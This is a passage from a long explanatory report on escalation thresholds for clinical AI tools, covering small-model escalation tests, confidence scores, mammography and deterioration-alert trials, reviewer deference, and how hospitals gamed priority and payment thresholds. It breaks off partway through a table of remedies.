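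Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B had the same results with the controller. They rarely escalated on their own, so the text searches probably determined nearly all the decisions.

The models often identified a danger but chose too weak an action. When escalation was needed, Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification instead 70% of the time. Gemma-3-4B listed the thyroid symptoms in the refill scenario but still asked for clarification. The checklist prompt raised its missed escalations to 48%, from 36% with the plain prompt.

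### What confidence added to the score

The model-uncertainty term contributed almost nothing. A tuned rule that used only confidence changed none of the models' actions. Rules that used only the three text searches matched the full score's utility for four models and exceeded it for Qwen3.5-9B (0.55 versus 0.45).

The models' average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The term 1 − confidence would therefore have a low effective weight. Confidence predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.77, so it was slightly informative for some models. A better measure of uncertainty might have been worth including in the score.

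### How far the controller's results carry over

The text searches depend on exact words. The researchers wrote 30 pairs of phrases, ten for each search, in which the second phrase meant roughly the same as the first. The searches found all the original phrases (recall 1.00) and none of the reworded ones (recall 0.00). For example, they missed "dyspnea" as a rewording of "shortness of breath" and "unspecified" as a rewording of "not stated".

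Detection fell to zero because the researchers deliberately chose words that the searches did not cover, so the result doesn't show how often the searches would miss problems in real messages. But "dyspnea" is an ordinary clinical word, and a search that misses it can't be the only safeguard. Comparing phrases by meaning, using a language model's embeddings, found 90% of the reworded warning signs, 60% of the conflicts and 30% of the missing facts. The test could not measure false alarms because every phrase in it contained a problem.

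Ordinary text also caused false alarms. One search for a numb arm matched letters inside "pharmacy, lot number". Others matched "no blisters" or mentions of a patient's past suicidal thoughts.

The thresholds transferred unevenly between tasks. When the researchers tuned them on three kinds of task and tested them on the fourth, utility ranged from 0.00 to 0.90, and the controller missed up to half of the needed escalations in evidence retrieval.

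As with the triage vignettes, the result depends on the share of cases that need a human, which was 31% in this test. If only 2% of 1,000 real requests needed one, a controller with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 84.5% would catch about 17 of the 20 and escalate about 152 others unnecessarily. On the same scoring, it would average 0.68, compared with 0.88 for never escalating. A higher penalty for misses would improve the controller's standing against never escalating, but would not always make it better than escalating everything. In this test, at a penalty of 20, the controller for Qwen3.5-9B scores −0.675, while escalating everything still scores −0.375.

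One researcher wrote the correct actions, and no clinician checked them. Some episodes also had more than one acceptable action. When those episodes were excluded, the controller still improved four models, but Qwen3.5-9B had the same utility with and without the controller. The test is good evidence that explicit checks for conflict, missing facts and danger can improve on a small model's own decision to escalate, at least in cases worded as the designers expected. The test included no frontier model, so the gain for a stronger model could be smaller.

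### A composite score that did not predict errors

A designer should check a composite confidence score against correctness before trusting it, as engineers at Cisco did. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes their system, which uses language models to diagnose faults in recorded Wi-Fi traffic. The score combines the validity of the cited evidence, agreement between repeated runs and agreement with a second model. Diagnoses that score below 0.70 go to a human.

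With an AUROC of 0.55, the score was little better than chance at predicting whether the repeated runs' majority diagnosis was correct. The runs often gave the same wrong answer, that nothing was faulty. For the final diagnosis, which another model produced after checking all the candidates against the recording, the AUROC was 0.41, but this is based on only four errors in 100 cases.

Henry and colleagues conclude that the score tracks how difficult or ambiguous a recording is rather than whether the diagnosis is correct. This conclusion is uncertain because a fault in the prompt lowered the evidence term in many cases. The scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, so a threshold of 0.70 would have sent every case to a human. Plotting the scores against the threshold before launch would reveal such a problem.

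### Deciding whether the rule passes

A good average on a small test may be luck. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test for a diagnostic agent. The model rates whether the findings it has collected are sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing its own diagnosis or reasoning. The hospital decides in advance to accept the half of cases with the highest ratings, then uses 120 to 300 local cases to set the matching threshold and does not change it afterwards.

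The rule passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval for accuracy among accepted cases is at least 95%. With 150 accepted cases, this allows at most three errors. If the rule fails, the hospital tests a slower one based on agreement between five runs. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

The researchers simulated this 200 times per data set by randomly splitting the cases into a certification set and a test set. On common acute conditions, the fast rule passed in 98% of splits and always met the target on the test cases. On acute abdominal pain, it passed in only 17.5%, and the slower rule usually took over. In 3.5% of splits, the procedure certified a rule that then missed the target. On cases from many specialties, no rule passed even with the target lowered to 90%.

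Two shortcuts weakened the protection. The first was searching the certification cases for the threshold that accepted the most patients, which made rules miss the target much more often on new cases. The second was a looser confidence limit, tried on liver cancer records without the radiologists' conclusions. It certified a rule in 22.5% of divisions of the records, and all of those rules then missed the target.

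The pass mark covers only the cases the system keeps, so a hospital also needs the joint results. When harms are rare, even a good rule can fail a small test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7% of kept renewals do harm, the renewal assistant would need a test of about 175 kept renewals with no harm. If the true rate were 0.75%, it would have only about a 27% chance of passing.

### A test protocol

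1. Before running anything, write down the acceptable actions for each case, the cost of each kind of error, the patient groups to compare and the pass mark. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026), the protocol on which Zheng and colleagues based their test, requires the first two. Two clinicians should label the cases independently and settle their differences.
2. Collect local cases in which problems are about as common as in daily work, and add extra cases from small patient groups, reporting these separately. Keep all versions of one case, and all requests from one patient, in the same set.
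3. Choose the weights and threshold on one set, lock them, and run the rule once on the other.
4. Compare the rule with escalating everything, escalating nothing, and simpler versions that each leave out one term. Remove any term that adds nothing.
5. Report missed and unnecessary escalations with confidence intervals, overall and by group, along with the expected number of reviews per day.
6. Reword the cases, delete facts, add contradictions and move warning signs to a later message. Check whether the decision changes when it should and stays the same when it should.
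7. Give clinicians the escalated cases with the real handover message, mixed with a random sample of kept cases, and calculate the joint result from what they decide.
8. If the rule misses the pass mark, send every case to a clinician until a revised rule passes on new cases.

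## How threshold triggers have performed in clinical care

The triggers with the best evidence from patient care estimate a risk or grade a case's urgency, then compare the result with one or more cut-offs. None of them calculates a composite utility, weighs benefit against harm or subtracts a term for uncertainty, so only the cut-offs can reflect a judgement about which errors matter most. Their results show what happens when a threshold determines which cases get more human attention, but not whether a composite utility would select cases better.

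### Mammography: one reader or two

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading guided by Transpara, commercial software that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of examinations get each score. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more and separately flagged the riskiest 1%. Radiologists were to recall the women in that 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

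At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the threshold determined only whether it got a second reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the standard group, a reduction of 44%. The threshold alone explains nearly all of this, because reading a tenth of the examinations twice and the rest once takes 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. If two radiologists had also read the examinations that scored 9, the reduction would have been about 40%.

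The second reading went to the exams most likely to show cancer. In earlier studies of past screening data, exams that scored 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the corresponding detection rates.

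| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The observed rate was 12% lower (roughly 82 cancers against 93), with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI procedure passed narrowly because the whole interval fell below the 20% limit, but the trial can't show that it reduces interval cancers.

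The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from extra detection at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screening and interval combined, that radiologists found at screening, so finding more cancers raises it even if just as many women later develop an interval cancer. With the AI group's detection rate, sensitivity would have been about 78% even at the standard group's interval-cancer rate.

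Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round would probably have found some of the additional cancers, and others might have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. In the interim results, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

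The study also cannot separate the effect of the threshold from the effects of the marks on the images, the visible risk scores and the instruction about the riskiest 1%. A single unit in Malmö did all the reading, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. A service with less experienced staff might lose more by giving up the second reader.

### Mammography: confident normals and second looks

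The German PRAIM study used two cut-offs. Software from the company Vara tagged 57% of examinations as normal, classed 1.5% as highly suspicious and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists first read the highly suspicious examinations without any warning. If a radiologist called one normal, an alert showed the suspicious area with a request for a second look.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) tracked the outcomes of AI alerts in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the software classed 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious and displayed an alert for 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases and recalled 541 of the women, of whom 204 had cancer, or about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers,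 but two radiologists read every examination, so the other reader might have caught some.

The comparison with ordinary screening is less reliable because the study was observational. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched back to their usual viewer for the rest. To account for this, the researchers adjusted for the radiologists involved and for whether the software had tagged the examination as normal.

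| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raises the gain in detection from about 8% to 18% and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, including a placebo comparison that showed almost no effect, as expected. Still, the main result depends more on a statistical model than MASAI's does. As in MASAI, more than half of the additional cancers were in situ. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

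Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would have risen by 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. But the calculation includes only cancers found at screening. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear later, as interval cancers, and the 2025 paper has no data on those.

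The radiologists' own findings also depended on how carefully they read. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with a normal tag, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and the women in the two groups may have differed. But radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with a normal tag and 30 seconds on an unlabelled one, so the tag may have made them less thorough. However, they recalled 1.2% of the women with normal tags, slightly more than the 1.1% recalled in the comparison group, which doesn't suggest that they simply trusted the tag.

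PRAIM's alert prompts the same person to reconsider. The response was stronger in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, where a risk score above a set value sent the examination to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had found anything (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

### Deterioration alerts

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, uses a trigger called the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, a statistical model estimates each ward patient's chance of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. An estimate of 8% or more produces an alert. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that at this threshold the model catches 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Setting the threshold at 8%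 implies that a missed deterioration is about 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary alert.

Ward staff don't see the score. Nurses at a remote centre first review the patient's record and, if concerned, contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the physician. In *What do we do after the pilot is done?*, Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) put the total at about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day.

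That is a light load, and Kaiser staffed it generously. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality, reports that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, enough to keep one on duty at all times if each works a 40-hour week. These nurses have no regular patients. They must respond within three hours, and their compliance has stayed above 90%.

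Kaiser piloted the programme at two hospitals, then introduced it in stages at the other 19. Escobar compared 15,487 hospital stays that triggered an alert with 28,462 that would have triggered one at hospitals still waiting for the programme. After adjustment for severity of illness and trends over time, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (confidence interval 10% to 22%). AHRQ reports an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points. If the programme caused all of this difference, it prevented about one death for every 26 stays with an alert.

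The model alone may not explain Kaiser's results. Kaiser chose the order in which most hospitals joined the programme for practical reasons rather than at random, and the comparison group included patients from the year before it began. The programme also brought new nurses, standard rescue procedures and better access to palliative care, so a hospital that bought only the model would not have everything Kaiser tested.

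Two randomised trials published in 2025 strengthen the case for such alerts. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues studied a much simpler trigger in 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The electronic record alerted staff when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The wards switched on the alert in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. That reduction is close to Kaiser's figure, and the trigger used no machine learning.

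In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN, which infers a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write down, and displays it as green, yellow or red. They randomised 74 hospital units with about 61,000 patient stays. In units with CONCERN, the hazard of death (the risk at any given moment in hospital) was 36% lower and stays were 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. Some of those transfers may have saved lives, but a hospital without spare intensive-care beds might not get the same result.

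The evidence for CHARTwatch, a Canadian alert system, is weaker. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, describes a study that compared general medical wards before and after the alerts began, with specialist wards that never had them as controls. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% on the general wards, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

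### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a threshold alert is a sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic records system many American hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before any independent evaluation. Sánchez summarises the external validation published in 2021, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, detected 33% of sepsis cases and gave false alarms in 17% of stays without sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply an alert in about 18% of all stays.

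| | Patients who triggered it | True cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | 18% of stays | 33% | 12% |
| Kaiser's monitor | 8% of stays | 49% | about 21% went to intensive care under usual care |
| PRAIM's second-look alert | 0.9% of examinations | not known | 9% |

The systems predict different events, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the last column shows that a trigger can be useful even when few of its alerts are correct. PRAIM's alerts were correct even less often than Epic's, but they were rare, took a radiologist a minute or two to settle, and appeared only after the radiologist had called the examination normal. A sepsis alert can come after staff have already recognised the infection, and then even a correct alert adds nothing.

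Epic has since replaced the model tested in the 2021 validation with a second version, released in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Each hospital therefore has to check how well its own version works, because it can't judge this from the 2021 figures or from another hospital's results with the new version.

### Language-model tools

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to read the clinician's notes during the visit and return a grade. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician may read, and red raises a safety concern that the clinician must look at before continuing. No grade sends the case to a second person. The model assigns grades without stated weights or a numerical cut-off, so its trade-off between missed problems and false alarms is hidden, as in the triage models discussed earlier.

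*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In that group, 3.8% of patients later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the tool improves the decisions clinicians record than that it improves patients' health.

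Clinicians had to look at red alerts but could still ignore them. At first, more than a third of visits by clinicians with the tool ended with a red grade still unresolved. The share fell to about a fifth after Penda coached clinicians and followed up on their use of the tool.

Utah's renewal pilot is closer to the invented assistant because its software is meant to act alone eventually. The software refers requests to a human based on drug exclusions and checks on the patient's answers and record, not a weighted score. Physicians found 69% of its escalations appropriate, which is far above the 9% or 12% in the table, but they were judging whether a request needed a human, not whether the drug would have done harm.

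The pilot's early results also can't show what happened to patients afterwards, or how the service performs when nobody checks the renewals.

There is a precedent for medical software that acts without a reviewer. Sánchez describes a prospective trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides alone whether a patient has eye disease. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. This task is much narrower than renewing 190 different drugs. Specialists can also check the system's answers by grading the same photographs, whereas the harm from a renewal may take months to appear.

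### What human review adds and removes

A threshold helps only if the person who receives the case improves the decision. The largest direct evidence comes from British breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second human reader with software from Google. Cases went to arbitration, where a pair of readers made the final decision, when the software and the remaining reader disagreed or, at one centre, whenever either wanted to recall the woman. Twenty-two readers took part, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

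Arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall. But it also cancelled the recall of about 117 women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months. The software had correctly flagged 93 of these women for recall. Of their cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

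The readers thus gave up one correct recall to avoid about 33 unnecessary ones. On these numbers, a screening service that regards a missed cancer as more than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall would have done better without arbitration.

The calculation probably overstates the readers' errors. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases with a known tumour location, the software had correctly advised recall but marked the wrong place, so further tests might have found nothing. In 24 others, it had marked only the tumour, and the readers still rejected its advice.

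After arbitration, one reader and the software performed about as well as two human readers, with sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. Sensitivity is low because the calculation includes cancers that surfaced up to three years later. Arbitration removed most of the software's advantage on interval cancers. The AI arm had picked up 32% of them before arbitration and the human arm 15%, but afterwards the figures were 9% and 6%.

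The software halved the number of first and second readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%. Warren and colleagues estimate a 40% saving in reading time if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under that assumption, the counts in their paper give a saving of about 34%. Both figures are below the 50% that a forecast would have given if it had counted only the readings saved.

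### Deference to the system's suggestion

Warren's readers rejected good advice, but other experiments found that readers also follow bad advice. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and they were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
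|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large effects, but the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, and the readings had no consequences for a patient. The experiment shows that experience only partly protects reviewers, but it doesn't give a catch rate that a clinic could use.

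Clinicians can also be misled when a system gives no warning. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Similarly, Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more treatments when the system withheld its prediction. A renewal assistant that lists possible problems could therefore make clinicians more likely to miss a problem it doesn't list.

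Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Those who received serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the effect. Removing the AI label might not help much either. In another experiment, the same bad advice did about as much damage when researchers attributed it to a human expert.

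In Utah, too, the reviewing physicians' 91% agreement with the software's renewals may partly reflect deference if they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. A clinic can avoid this problem by having reviewers judge a random sample of requests before they see the recommendation.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a good suggestion. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access scored so far below the model. It used an old model and invented cases, but it suggests that giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee the better of the two judgements.

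The results are better when the reviewer can check a suggestion quickly. In a randomised trial of software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The doctor only has to look at the place the software marks. The handover message "potassium 5.8 on 3 March" should likewise be easier to check than "elevated risk", although nobody has tested this for renewals.

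Routine use of AI may weaken doctors' skills. A study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered only three months on either side and was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, human reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors over the years a clinic relies on them.

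### Alert fatigue, rare cases and delay

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully as alerts become more frequent or more often wrong. Ancker and colleagues measured it in a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, who were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. Visits with more reminders may also differ in other ways, so the reminders may not account for the whole decline.

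Kaiser dealt with the problem by not showing scores to ward staff and paying other nurses to filter them. PRAIM dealt with it by setting a high cut-off and issuing no alert when a radiologist was already suspicious. Radiologists accepted 48% of its alerts, but Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the other 1,156 correctly flagged a cancer.

Even an attentive reviewer may miss a larger share of true cases when they are rare. In a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers weren't clinicians, but the result bears directly on escalation rules. Lowering a threshold adds safer cases to the queue, so harmful ones become rarer and the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. In the earlier test of four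 rules for the renewal assistant, sending 200 requests to the clinician produced a queue in which 7% were harmful. Sending all 1,000 reduced that to 2%. The calculation assumed that the clinician would catch half the harmful requests in either queue, which probably overstates how many they would catch when reviewing all 1,000.

A good trigger can select cases with a higher rate of disease than the population they come from. Screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women in Germany, whereas PRAIM's alerts led to about 91 per 1,000. Besides saving reviewers' time, this higher yield is one reason to keep the review queue short.

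Delay can cancel the benefit of a correct escalation. Kaiser's three-hour limit is reasonable for an alert that predicts 12 hours ahead, but it would be far too long for a stroke. In a randomised trial at four stroke centres, software checked brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerted the whole team by group message. Sánchez reports that clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner. The trial had only 243 treated patients and could not establish whether they recovered better.

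For the renewal assistant, the delay comes mainly from the queue. If 50 requests a day cross the threshold and clinicians can review 40, the backlog grows by ten a day. After a month, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than a week for review. A patient who requested a renewal with five days of tablets left would run out before the review. The score of −0.3 for a review does not include that harm, so the clinic would need to make the score more negative as the wait grows, set a maximum waiting time, or authorise a short supply of drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly.

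## Gaming, drift and revision after deployment

A threshold turns a small difference in a score into a large difference in treatment, money or workload. If clinicians catch 90% of harmful renewals, the assistant takes minutes to renew a request with a 1.6% chance of harm, but sends one with a 1.8% chance to a clinician, and that patient may wait more than a week if the queue is long. At both risks, the two options differ by less than 0.03 in expected utility. The designer has put the threshold where the choice hardly matters on average, but it matters a lot to a patient who is running out of tablets or a clinic that pays for each review. Leaving one symptom off a form may be enough to move a request across the threshold.

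The harm from gaming depends on how far the recorded risk is from the true risk. Recording a patient's 1.8% risk as 1.6% does almost no harm. But if a 10% risk is recorded as 1.6%, the assistant renews at an expected utility of −1.10, when a review would have had an expected utility of 0.40.

### Heart transplants after the 2018 rule change

In October 2018, the United States replaced its three priority tiers for adult heart transplants with six statuses. A patient's status depends partly on which treatment doctors choose to give. Patients can qualify for status 2, the second highest, if they are treated with a balloon pump, a catheter in the aorta that inflates and deflates to help the heart pump blood. The pump is cheaper and easier to insert than most other devices that qualify a patient for that status.

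People who commented on the draft rule in 2016 warned that hospitals would use balloon pumps to raise their patients' priority. Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, reports that the share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the change to nearly 40% afterwards. *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival* reports a rise from 7% to 28% among people who received only a heart.

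The shift occurred at most centres. In *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021) compared listings after the change with those from matching months before it. Centres listed 25.5% of candidates in the top two statuses, compared with the 7.0% predicted from the earlier pattern. After adjustment for candidates' characteristics, 91 of 96 centres exceeded their expected share, by 4.8% to 50.4%.

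Those figures show that practice changed, but doctors might have had good medical reasons to prefer the pump. Two further findings make gaming a more likely explanation. Patients who qualified through the pump died on the waiting list at rates closer to those of status 3 patients than to those of other status 2 patients. And of 2,206 status 2 listings based on a balloon pump, only 17% to 35%, depending on the data source, recorded a prior attempt with an adequate dose of inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. The rest would have failed the stricter rule that the transplant network later proposed. Some might have passed if the rule had existed at the time, because hospitals had no reason to document a drug trial that nobody required.

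It is harder to establish whether patients suffered. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared high-priority candidates before and after the change, excluding those on a heart-lung support machine. The share who died or became too ill for a transplant while waiting fell from 19% to 7%, and the median wait of those who received a heart fell from 71 to 19 days. Survival three years after the transplant hardly changed, going from 86% to 85%.

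Healthier patients with pumps may have lowered the later group's rate of death or deterioration, but they can't account for the whole fall. Even if none of the 1,739 patients listed with a pump had died or deteriorated, the rate among everyone else would have been 11%. The comparison still leaves out people whom the new rule moved to lower statuses. The share of heart-only recipients with a durable implanted pump fell from 49% to 30%, and a study of high-priority candidates can't show what happened to patients with these pumps who kept waiting.

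Hospitals can also request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the standard criteria. The patient gets the higher status at once, and a regional board reviews the request later. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found that boards approved 96.9% of requests. In the later published version, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, 3,007 of 11,508 patients received a heart before the board had received the application. The boards later denied requests for 174 of them.

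The preprint, which covers fewer patients, reports 115 such transplants and estimates that they bypassed 7,381 other candidates. Of those candidates, 117 died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. The exceptions cannot account for all 117 outcomes, because the 115 hearts could have gone to at most 115 of the bypassed candidates, and many of the 117 would not have been next in line.

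Not all exceptions are attempts to game the system. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that exception patients in statuses 1 and 2 were less likely to die waiting than other patients in the same status, but exception patients in statuses 3 and 4 were more likely to. Even in statuses 1 and 2, exception patients' death rates were closer to those of their own status than to those of any lower status.

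### Birth weights and the four-hour limit

Staff in German hospitals gamed payment thresholds by changing patients' records rather than their treatment. Since 2003, payment for a newborn's care has depended partly on birth weight and jumps at eight thresholds, so hospitals receive more for a preterm baby recorded a few grams below one. In *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (2015), Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein used national birth statistics from 1996 to 2010 and hospital data from 2006 to 2011. They estimated that hospitals had put at least 12,000 preterm babies in too low a weight class and gained more than €100 million, or over €8,000 a baby on those two figures.

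The misrecording was more common at thresholds with larger payments and in hospitals that went on to treat the baby themselves. Staff misrecorded weights less often for babies unlikely to survive and more often for babies likely to cost more to treat than others of the same weight. Some of the extra money therefore went to cases that the weight classes underpaid. Insurers bore the loss that the study measured. An error of a few grams would hardly alter a drug dose, but it does make the records less reliable near each threshold.

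From the mid-2000s, emergency departments in England had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours, and departures clustered just before the limit. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the four-hour clock had not yet started, until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used hospital records linked to deaths, and the pile-up of waits ending near the limit, to estimate how long patients would have waited without it. The policy shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also led doctors to order more treatment in the emergency department and admit more patients, some of them probably just to meet the limit. Deaths among affected patients fell by 14%, which the economists attribute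 mainly to the shorter waits. The estimate depends on their reconstruction of what would have happened without the limit, which nobody observed. Still, it suggests that a pile-up at a threshold isn't always evidence of harm, because the target changed real behaviour as well as the records, and some of those changes helped patients.

### Detecting gaming

When nobody manipulates a score, the number of cases usually changes smoothly across a cut-off. A sudden excess of cases just on the favourable side is called bunching. Suppose 100 renewal requests score within 0.1 percentage points of the 1.7% threshold. If the distribution is nearly flat there, about 50 should fall on each side. A split of 70 below and 30 above would occur by chance less than once in 10,000.

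A more careful version, the density test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008, fits a smooth curve to the number of cases on each side of the cut-off and tests whether the two curves meet there. Rounding can produce false positives, since midwives may round birth weights to the nearest 10 or 50 grams regardless of the payment rules. Analysts therefore repeat the test at values where nothing changes, or on data from before the threshold existed. The German birth statistics included seven years of such data.

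A density test misses manipulation that moves cases far past the threshold. It also misses manipulation in both directions, as when some patients hide symptoms to avoid a review and others exaggerate them to get one. It can't be applied to the heart statuses, which are classes with no underlying score, so researchers had to compare the number of listings with an expected number and check whether patients in the same class had similar death rates. A clinic can check renewals in a similar way by comparing harm rates among requests with equal scores but different sources of information.

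An audit provides more direct evidence. The clinic draws a random sample of requests that fell below the threshold, and someone who doesn't know the scores obtains the inputs again from the laboratory, the pharmacy or the patient. If 5% of the requests have altered inputs, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling only requests just below the threshold would find small manipulations faster but could miss the most harmful ones, such as the patient whose 10% risk became 1.6%.

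### What the remedies cost

A continuous score removes the jump between classes, as in the lung allocation score. A renewal request either goes to a clinician or doesn't, but the chance that it goes can rise gradually with risk. Suppose the assistant sends no requests to review at a 0.7% risk and all of them at 2.7%, with a steady rise in between. Lowering the estimated risk by 0.2 percentage points within that range then reduces the chance of review by 10 points. With a fixed threshold, the same change could reduce it from 100% to zero. The gradual rule loses at most about 0.02 in expected utility per request, because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. It is harder to accept that two patients with the same risk may be treated differently by chance.

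| Remedy | What it does to the incentive | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
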